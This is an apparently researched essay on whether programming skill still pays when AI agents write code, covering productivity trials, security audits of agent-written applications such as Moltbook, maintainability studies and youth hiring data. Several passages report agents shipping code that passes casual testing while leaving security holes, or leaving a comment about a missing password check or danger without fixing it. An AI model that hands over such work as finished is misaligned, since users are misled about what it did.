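Programming skill was not enough to get good results from AI in an early 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers and collected 246 real tasks from their own projects. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and when they could, they usually used Cursor with Claude models of the time. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

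The tools in that trial are long out of date. It also had no beginners, so it can't show whether experience helped or hindered. The developers knew their projects very well, which may have left little for the AI to add. But the trial does show that good programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason to be wary of people's own reports of their gains from agents. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

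METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less, but both estimates are uncertain and consistent with no speed-up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) argue in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the true effect was probably larger, because the trial had lost many of the people and tasks that would have shown it. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long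 each task took.

There may have been real differences among the developers too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, gives speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the task and developer. The participants had a median of ten years' experience, so years of programming alone probably don't explain who gained most.

In METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all had eight hours of working time to make the same program for training AI models run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared models, but the same design could compare programmers with vibe coders if everyone used the same model.

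### Experiments that give everyone the same task

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have compared the results that programmers and people who have never programmed get from coding agents. The closest are two experiments with students.

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) tested 100 students from universities in Zurich. Each student had to copy a small application, add a feature to one, and build an unfamiliar one that they could only describe feature by feature. They wrote prompts to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and tried out the result, but never saw the code. A grader scored each application without knowing whose work it was. The students also took a computer science test and a general reasoning test, and wrote an essay.

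Students who knew more computer science did better at vibe coding. The correlation between computer science and vibe coding scores was 0.39, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one. For writing it was 0.29. Squaring these correlations shows that computer science scores account for about 15% of the variation in vibe coding scores, and writing scores for about 8%. When the researchers allowed for general reasoning ability, the correlations fell to 0.28 and 0.19, and the one for writing was no longer statistically significant.

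This is the best evidence that programming knowledge in itself helps people direct an agent. None of the students could read the code, so the stronger ones must have gained their advantage in some other way, perhaps by describing features in terms the model could use or by making better guesses about what had gone wrong when a button failed. But this is only a correlation, so we don't know whether a vibe coder would improve by taking a programming course. All the students had already passed an introductory course, so we also don't know how far behind them a complete beginner would be. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite work from 2025 that compared people with and without programming experience, though only at explaining a problem in words to an AI model or to another person. The programmers had a modest advantage, but how people communicated, for example by giving plenty of examples, mattered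 more than whether they could program.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, got a different result when they asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. About half had an agent that edited their code directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to do most of the programming themselves. All the students first took a quiz on web programming languages. Those with higher scores built more accurate games in the chatbot group, but scores made no clear difference in the agent group, because nearly everyone in it did well.

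The difficulty of the tasks may explain why the two experiments disagree. The Zurich students earned only 45% of the available marks on average, so the better ones had plenty of room to stand out. When an agent can do nearly all of a job from a simple request, a person's skill can do little to improve the result. An employer judging the finished games in Balepur and colleagues' experiment could not have picked out the better programmers among the students who used the agent.

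She could have done so by asking them about their code. Students answered questions about what parts of it did and what would happen if a line changed, without being able to look at the rest of the program. Those who had done better on the quiz gave better answers, whether they had used the agent or the chatbot. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, colour the symbols and make a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. Students who had shown a better understanding of their code tended to do better at this too. But among those who had built their game with the agent, the initial quiz score did not reliably predict who would manage the additions. Each group had fewer than 30 students and little time, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the stronger programmers.

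## What happens when nobody reads the code?

When people try out new software, they mostly check that it does what they asked for and seldom check that it does nothing else. The double-booking fault in the hairdresser's form, for example, could also lose data. If the agent stores each booking under its time slot, a second booking for the same slot overwrites the first, erasing the first customer's name and number. The hairdresser sees one booking in the slot, as she would expect, so she doesn't notice the problem until both customers turn up.

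How much an employer gains from a programmer who can spot such faults depends on how often agents leave them, whether agents can also find them, and who pays for the damage.

### Faults that trying it out won't reveal

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined public applications that agents had written almost entirely. In one of them, the login code looked up a user's email address and let the user in without checking the password. Anyone who tested the page with their own email and password would have got in and concluded that it worked. They would have had to open the file to spot the problem, but they would hardly have needed to be a programmer, because the agent had left a note there in plain English saying that the password check was still missing.

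Another fault took more knowledge to spot. The code called an encryption function that does not exist. When the call failed, the program kept storing secrets without effective encryption. To catch this, a reader would have to know which functions the library contains, or be suspicious enough to look them up.

### How Moltbook exposed its users

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that drew a lot of attention in early 2026. Its founder said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes what its researchers found when they looked at the site that January.

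Moltbook stored its data in Supabase, a database service popular with vibe coders because it is easy to set up. A visitor's browser contacts the database using a key that anyone can find in the web page's code. This is normal and safe if the owner has turned on Row Level Security, a set of rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read or change any record.

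The researchers found the key within minutes. It gave them access to 1.5 million tokens that would let an attacker take over any agent's account, 35,000 email addresses, and thousands of private conversations. Some of those conversations contained keys to users' OpenAI accounts, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook. The researchers could also rewrite posts that thousands of AI agents were reading.

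Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first fix came less than two hours later but left private messages open, and the second still let strangers edit posts. After the third, Wiz found more exposed tables, and Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00 the next morning. Another researcher had discovered the underlying fault independently, so it can't have been very hard to find.

Reading the code might not have prevented this, because the code had no errors and the missing protection belonged in the database. A programmer who had used Supabase would probably have known to check for it, but a good programmer who had never used it might not. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier example, a 2025 vulnerability record describing inadequate Row Level Security in sites built with Lovable, a tool that makes applications from descriptions. Wiz suggests that AI tools could turn the protection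 on by default, in which case nobody would need to know about it.

### How often do agents leave security holes?

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities (faults an attacker can exploit). For each task, they removed the code around the vulnerability, which could be a single function or thousands of lines. The agent then had to rewrite the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

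Five of the six agents produced working code about 90% of the time. But the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. Wu and colleagues also repeated the tests on four of the models with one extra sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities":

| Model | Working and secure | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
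| Claude Fable 5 | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Wu and colleagues chose tasks where the original developers had left a security hole, and mostly favoured the harder ones, so their result doesn't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. They didn't ask any programmers to attempt the same tasks, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether people would have done better.

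The audit by Deng and colleagues is closer to ordinary use. They picked 200 live web applications at random from 984 and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the sample. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities in total and rated about two thirds of them as high or critical in severity. They did not compare these applications with ones written by people. They also counted an application as vibe-coded if AI had written at least 90% of it, so the audit doesn't show whether the owners had read the code or were able to.

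*SWE-chat* (2026) used an automatic scanner to count the vulnerabilities that each recorded change added to a project. Vibe-coded changes added 0.47 per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when a person and an agent worked on the code together and 0.12 when a person worked alone. Using an agent therefore made little difference when a person stayed involved. However, the people who vibe coded may have been less skilled or doing different work, and scanners recognise only certain patterns of bad code.

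The agents in Wu and colleagues' tests were best at avoiding memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list. About a third of their attempts at those tasks were working and secure, compared with fewer than 1% when the danger was that a program would reveal information it should have withheld. Careful code checks the length of a list whatever the program is for, but which information to withhold depends on who will use the program and why. The hairdresser knows as well as any programmer that strangers shouldn't see her customers' phone numbers, but she doesn't know she has to tell the agent.

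### Do newer models write safer code?

Better models seem to help up to a point. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities they had found, restored each project to its state before the vulnerability appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. GPT-5.6-Luna, the weakest of three related models, recreated the vulnerability in 39.5% of attempts. The middle model, Terra, recreated it in 25.7%, and the strongest, Sol, did no better than Terra, at 26.2%.

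The wording of the request mattered at least as much. Telling Terra that the code should be ready for production cut the rate to 11.0%, and giving it a set of security instructions cut it to 11.9%. A vibe coder could do either without learning to program. But a detailed request like one a programmer might write, full of technical instructions but with none about security, raised the rate to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed these requests too literally and used less of its own judgement.

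Neither study ran older and newer generations of models on the same tasks, so we can't draw a trend from them. They also didn't test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are stronger than the models they used. But in 2026, models that wrote working code nine times out of ten were still leaving many holes in it.

### Is AI-written code harder to change?

Code that works well today can also be hard to change next year. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers.

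In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a recipe-search application written in Java. Thirty-nine used AI and 37 did not, mostly according to how they already liked to work. The AI users' median time was 30.7% shorter, but participants were not randomly assigned to use AI. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and added another feature without AI.

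The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The finished programs scored almost the same for code quality, 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10, on a measure from Borg's employer, CodeScene.

This is reassuring about programmers who use AI, but not conclusive. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, enough to reliably detect only a large difference. We also can't draw conclusions about vibe coders from the trial, because nearly everyone in it could program, and they worked between October 2024 and January 2025, mostly with tools that completed code or answered questions. One participant who used AI in the first phase felt that 30 years of development experience had been important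 for recognising its poor code and dead ends.

Studies of agents that keep extending their own work are less encouraging. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), no agent completed every stage of any problem, and the agents' code was more than twice as verbose as the code in 473 ordinary Python projects. But verbosity itself may not matter much. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compared how well agents could build on code written by agents and by people. It concluded that agent-written code creates maintenance problems that compound, and that the usual measures of code quality generally don't explain them.

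In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan (2026) gave agents the same task twice, starting once from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. This was mainly because their earlier changes had already broken some of the tests. The code itself was not much harder to work with. If so, a vibe coder could avoid much of this drop by rejecting any change that breaks an existing test, though she would still need a person or an agent to have written good tests.

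### Supervisory engineering work

Employed programmers already spend part of their time catching an AI's mistakes. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of professional engineers who used AI. The first, in October 2024, had 158 respondents. The second, six months later, had 101, including 95 from the first. The share who said that using AI meant they spent less time writing code rose slightly, from 80% to 82%.

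Of six tasks, only reviewing code took more time on average, and the increase was small. Vella and Blincoe suspect that the usual categories miss much of the new work, since an engineer who rejects a suggestion halfway through writing a function may not count this as review. They propose the term "supervisory engineering work", which has three parts. Directing means telling the AI what to do and giving it the background it needs. Evaluating means reading what it produces and deciding what to keep. Correcting means fixing the errors and fitting the result into the existing code.

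A vibe coder can direct an agent, perhaps very well, but she can judge the product only by using it. To fix a bug, she has to describe the symptoms and ask the agent to try again.

The idea of supervisory work comes largely from engineers' written comments, and the survey didn't measure how much time they spent on it. The survey took place before most engineers were using agents, and it left out people who had given up on AI. Still, the engineers seem to have become more worried about the code they were accepting. The share who named maintainability as their main concern about AI rose from 3% to 19%.

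### Who gets paid to find and repair the faults?

The optimistic argument for skilled programmers is that agents produce so much faulty code that somebody has to clean it up. Michels and colleagues do cite data from software teams in which the time spent on code review had risen by 441%, but that doesn't show that anyone was hiring. A firm may give the extra review to its existing engineers, who then have less time for other things.

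Outsiders who find faults don't always get paid either. Wiz told Moltbook about its database without charge, though such discoveries bring a security company publicity. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities in it. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, ended the scheme after six years because AI-generated junk reports were taking up too much of the maintainers' time. Michels and colleagues note that Stenberg also praises what skilled people can do with AI, which has helped them find deep vulnerabilities that earlier tools missed.

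The main reason to doubt that repair will provide much lasting work is that agents can find faults. Deng and colleagues relied on agents for most of their audit. Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and removed faults that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then investigated each candidate and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 92%. The automated audits took about 39 minutes of computing time per application. When two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications themselves, they found nothing that the audit had missed.

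The owners could presumably have found most of these vulnerabilities before launch by running a similar audit. But a vibe coder who ran only the first step would have received about 56 reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms, for an application with about six real vulnerabilities. The checking agent removed most of the false alarms, so she might not need a specialist to filter them out for much longer. For now, it helps to have someone who can set up the audit and tell which findings matter.

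Agents don't always fix the faults they find. In the experiment that recreated old vulnerabilities, the agent recognised the danger in about a fifth of the cases where it wrote insecure code, but it often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. *SWE-chat* found that changes of every kind, including those by people working alone, introduced more vulnerabilities than they fixed.

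Using several models should catch more flaws than using one. In Wu and colleagues' tests, at least one of six models wrote working, secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best single model. All six failed on the other 56%, but they were writing code without a reminder about security, and might do better if asked to review it.

This evidence suggests that programmers who only look for familiar kinds of fault will soon offer little that an agent doesn't. Employers have better reason to pay people who can decide what a system must never do and investigate when the agents' repairs keep failing.

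### Who pays when the software fails?

If someone vibe codes a tool to sort copies of her holiday photos, the most she can lose is an afternoon. Paying a programmer to read the code would cost more than the tool is worth. The same is true of many prototypes, provided they don't hold real data and people actually throw them away.

Failures matter more when other people depend on the software. One application that Deng and colleagues audited, which belonged to a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information and had another security hole that would have let an attacker take full control of its server. A worker needs a higher success rate to be worth hiring when failures cost more, and for software like this, careful review costs little compared with a failure.

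The law makes a similar distinction in some places. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, but it requires a business that holds its customers' personal data to protect it with appropriate security. A salon in Paris would therefore be responsible for protecting the data collected through its booking form, even if an AI wrote the software and nobody at the salon could read the code.

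An employer in that position has a reason to pay for someone who can check the software, but she doesn't have to employ that person herself. The salon could subscribe to a booking service whose own engineers check the software. Many engineers in Vella and Blincoe's survey considered themselves responsible for whatever the AI wrote, and some had less trust in colleagues who relied on it heavily.

When a program's flaws harm people other than its maker, the maker has less reason to pay for skill. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Meta announced it was buying the company and hiring both founders, less than six weeks after Wiz found the security hole in Moltbook. Meta praised the platform's new ideas. The people whose email addresses and private messages had been exposed had no say in whether anyone checked the database.

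## Who is being hired for software work?

US employers have advertised more software jobs since early 2025, mostly for experienced people. But they have not hired more software engineers, and job prospects have worsened for workers in their early twenties. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. None of the main studies compares people who can program with people who can't, so they offer only indirect evidence about vibe coders.

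### Jobs, hires and openings

The United States had about 1.9 million jobs for software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers in 2025, with median pay of $134,040, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The closest monthly series covers computer systems design, an industry that writes and runs software for other companies. It includes accountants and receptionists at computer systems design firms but excludes programmers who work for a bank or a car maker.

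The US computer systems design industry employed 2,366,400 people in July 2026, according to FRED's *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2026), which republishes Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The number had hardly changed since March. A January release of the same series put employment at 2,417,600 in August 2025. The two releases imply a fall of about 2% in 11 months, though part of it may come from the bureau's revisions to past figures.

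Hiring has fallen much further than employment. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the 2022 peak. Employment can still hold fairly steady if fewer people leave their jobs.

Since January 2024, openings for engineers at technology companies have risen 44% while hiring has fallen 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to hire. That may be right, but the figure for openings is worldwide while the figure for hiring covers only the United States. Employers may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

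Even the openings have now stalled. They grew by 15% in 2025 but by only 2.5% over the past year, and there were fewer in November 2026 than in March. The wider job market was picking up at the time, with US openings of all kinds reaching 7.7 million in October, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years* (2026).

### The 15% rise in US listings

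US software listings rose by almost 15% between 24 February 2025 and June 2026, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Indeed's postings for all occupations fell by 7% over the same period. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported the rise in October, using a figure that CNBC had taken from the Hiring Lab and published the day before. The figure doesn't cover the autumn.

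Indeed started counting on 24 February because Anthropic launched Claude Code that day. Software postings were falling that month, so the start date affects the size of the rise. In June 2026 postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level, which Indeed's index sets at 100, so the index stood at 72.5. Indeed's reported rise of 15% therefore implies a starting point of about 63. The index was at 66.0 on 7 February, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026). Starting 17 days earlier would have reduced the reported rise to about 10%.

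Indeed says the timing of the launch "is a coincidence that cannot be ignored", but accepts that it doesn't prove anything. Some wider evidence supports the idea that AI is now creating demand. Between May 2025 and May 2026, postings generally recovered most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but postings in these occupations had also fallen most since 2022, so they had the most room to recover. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve note (Liu and Webber, 2026), found no sign that firms or industries that adopted more AI had cut their job postings. It looked at total postings, so it could have missed a fall in programming jobs offset by growth elsewhere in the firm.

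Indeed also found that senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Senior roles made up 69.3% of all software postings in the first quarter of 2026, according to a separate analysis by the Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), so postings below senior level must have grown at nearly the same rate as senior ones. The shift towards senior roles happened earlier and more slowly, with their share of technology postings rising by about nine percentage points between 2019 and 2025. Most of that came from mid-level jobs, whose share fell by 7.7 points, while the entry-level share fell by just over one.

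Entry-level jobs made up only 4.5% of software postings in early 2026, compared with 46% of postings in the whole economy, so their share had little room to fall further.

Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the increase in software postings, and many of these were also senior. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47% of software postings in April mentioned AI. A mention could mean that the employer wants someone who works well with agents, or only that the company sells an AI product.

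The recovery extended beyond the United States. Software's share of all job postings rose in most of the large economies Indeed examined, though not in Germany or France.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records are better evidence of who employers hire than job advertisements, which cost little to post. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The August 2026 revision uses data through June and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that have appeared in the records every month since January 2021.

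Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how much of each occupation's work a language model could speed up or take over. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

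Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations by June 2026 and grown by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. Roughly half of this shortfall is a fall in employment, and the rest is missed growth. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

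Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

Employers mostly made the change by hiring fewer young people. Hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages. Among young people, the departure rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. A wave of dismissals would have raised the rate in the most exposed jobs.

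Base pay has hardly changed with exposure to AI. If AI had removed only the easy tasks from these jobs, Autor and Thompson's model would predict higher pay for fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be removing both easy and hard tasks, with opposite effects on pay, or that pay is slow to adjust. Their data leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of pay in software.

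How people use AI seems to matter. Anthropic publishes estimates of how often people in each occupation hand a task over to Claude and how often they work through it with Claude. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell most in occupations where people tended to hand tasks over. There was no such link for working together with Claude, which was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

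Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may replace knowledge from courses and textbooks more easily than knowledge from practice. Employment of experienced workers did grow faster in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice, even after the researchers adjusted for education. The corresponding result for young workers and textbook knowledge was weaker and lost statistical significance after the same adjustment.

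### Software developers by age

Software developers are in the most exposed group. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the payroll figures every month, reported large declines in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers.

Tech Times UK reports that employment of the youngest developers has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index by way of CNBC. This is a different measure from the 19% shortfall, although the numbers are similar. The 2024 date may be a mistake, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure changes in employment from November 2022.

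For a while, base pay also grew somewhat faster for the youngest developers than for older ones. This could mean young programmers had become scarce. It could also happen without anyone getting a rise if firms mainly stopped hiring at the lower end of the pay scale.

Employment among customer service representatives shows much the same pattern by age as among developers, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded all computer occupations, their main estimate for young workers barely changed. So whatever is holding back young developers is probably not specific to programming. This weakens any argument that draws conclusions about the value of knowing how to code from the fall in young developers' jobs.

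### Junior jobs at firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms to see whether those that cut junior jobs were the ones using AI, which comparing occupations can't show. The May 2026 version uses LinkedIn résumés from 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, together with the firms' job postings.

A firm counted as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone whose job was to build generative AI into the firm's work. Keyword searches picked out possible postings, and a language model then checked whether each job fit this definition. The search found 10,433 adopters by March 2025, which made up 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

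Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, to rule out a general hiring freeze as the cause, and again found a fall of about 9%.

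As in the payroll study, the cause was slower hiring. Juniors at adopting firms were less likely to leave than juniors elsewhere, and slightly more likely to be promoted. Adopting firms also removed tasks that AI could do from their advertisements for junior jobs, but not senior ones.

However, the fall in junior hiring began in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared and two years before Claude Code. The chatbots of that time could hardly have done many junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, since not hiring someone is cheaper than dismissing them later. If those firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring may recover. The data can't show whether this explanation is right, and they end too early to show much about the effect of coding agents.

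The definition of an adopter also misses firms where employees started using AI on their own. Counting those firms as non-adopters would probably make the measured difference too small.

### Is AI the cause?

Both studies face the objection that something else happened to the same workers at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how far young people's employment in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed group by June 2026, then allowed for several other explanations:

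| What the estimate allows for | Gap for ages 22–25 | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | Yes |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points | Borderline |
| All three | 8.0 points | No |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and more expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference in the table. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software. Stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no difference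 between adopters and other firms in how junior employment responded to unexpected rate changes.

**Trends before ChatGPT.** Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, so some of the later fall was a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young people's employment in the most exposed group gained about 13 points on the least exposed group by mid-2020 and has since lost about 30. A return to normal explains the first 13 points of that loss but not the other 17, which took the group below where it had been in 2018 and 2019. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier part. That is hard to reconcile with the fall Hosseini and Lichtinger find from early 2023, unless employers were acting in anticipation.

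Allowing for education halves the gap. In a second sample of firms, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Graduates may have been having a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be best at the work graduates do. In the second case, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range, which seems fair, but AI's effect could still be much smaller than the headline figure.

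**Remote work.** *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the view that AI reduced junior hiring. It uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The occupations that people can do from home are mostly the same ones that AI can help with, and software developers rank near the top on both measures. Estimated separately, each factor predicts that by 2025 the junior share of new hires fell about five percentage points more in an occupation well above average on that factor than in one well below. When both were estimated together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

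Remote work could hurt juniors because they need more supervision. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers received 18.3% more feedback and wrote better code when they sat near their colleagues, with younger engineers gaining most. Firms and regions that actually advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors, so the finding doesn't depend only on which jobs people could do from home.

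In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two teams used different records, and one defined juniors by age while the other used role and work history. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers lost ground in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

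For programmers, this dispute is hard to settle because nearly all of them are highly exposed to both AI and remote work. The next few years may help. Rachitsky reports that remote jobs are at a record low in his data on technology companies. If remote work was the main reason those companies avoided juniors, junior hiring should start to recover as people return to the office. Lambert and Schindler themselves don't rule out large effects from AI, and their data end in 2025.

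The payroll data may also exaggerate the problem. ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical US firms, and more of their workers are in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23.1 and 21.3 points. Many programmers work in those industries, so the payroll figures are probably a better guide to software than to the economy as a whole.

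### Evidence from other countries

Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues used Swedish employers' monthly payroll reports to the tax authority to compare occupations within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed ones. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected.

Again, the change came almost entirely through hiring. Sweden's job protection rules favour the longest-serving employees, so firms find it hard to replace existing staff with better candidates but easy to stop recruiting.

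In the Swedish study, total vacancies began falling in April 2022, when Sweden's central bank first raised interest rates. The further fall in exposed occupations after ChatGPT was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Interest rates therefore seem to explain the general shortage of openings, but not why young people in exposed occupations fell behind others at the same employer.

Results from other countries vary. Lodefalk and colleagues found a decline in Sweden even after adjusting their sample to match Finland's mix of jobs, but a closely related study found no comparable effect in Finland. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study that found little effect of AI on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI cut employment, mainly of juniors. AI models are much the same everywhere, so the differences must come from how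 employers use them or how young people enter work.

### Are the juniors vibe coders?

These results don't show that programming skill has lost its value, because employers are avoiding junior customer service workers as well as people who have just learned to program. Nothing in these studies suggests that vibe coders are getting the jobs that young programmers used to get. Entry-level software jobs usually require a bachelor's degree, according to Indeed, and many of the graduates who can't get these jobs could find the fault in the hairdresser's booking form.

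None of the studies measured programming skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age, so a 40-year-old who retrained as a developer last year counts as experienced. Hosseini and Lichtinger used an algorithm that assigns each position a seniority level. Indeed classifies jobs by their duties and requirements, and the jobs it classifies as senior typically require at least five years of experience. Age and seniority are related to programming skill, but also to industry knowledge, management experience and having a record that an employer can check.

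Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors from middling universities lost the most ground at adopting firms, while those from the most and least prestigious ones lost less. This suggests that the firms weren't just turning away the weakest candidates, since we would then expect juniors from the least prestigious universities to have done worst. But prestige is only a rough sign of how well a university's graduates can program.

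An employer can value a graduate's programming skill and still not hire her. In the earlier calculation, where a success is worth $10,000 and a failure costs $100,000, a worker must succeed 91% of the time to be worth hiring. Suppose that, with the same agent, an experienced programmer succeeds 95% of the time, a graduate 89% and a vibe coder 80%. The graduate's skill is worth much more than the vibe coder's, but the employer hires neither because both fall below 91%.

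The studies would also miss most successful vibe coders. An accountant who builds her own invoice tool is still listed as an accountant in payroll records. Someone who vibe codes a product and starts a company around it probably won't appear in the ADP sample, because few firms in it have under ten employees.

Product managers decide what a product should do and usually leave the programming to others, so their job market may be the closest evidence of what employers will pay for the ability to direct software work without writing code. Rachitsky finds that openings for product managers have risen by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers, and that product managers' share of hires across five core product roles grew from 16% in 2021 to 21%. This is some evidence that deciding what to build has held its value better than building it. But the number of product managers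 hired has not grown, and companies usually want people who already know the product or its customers, so a vibe coder without that experience would have the same trouble as the graduate.

Failing to get a first job can do lasting harm. People who enter work when hiring is weak can earn less for up to a decade, according to Indeed. Employers may also regret not hiring beginners, because someone has to train the experienced programmers they will want in ten years. If few firms do, the young programmers who get in now could become scarce and well paid, unless agents have learned to do senior work by then.

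## What do employers test for, and do they pay people who cannot program?

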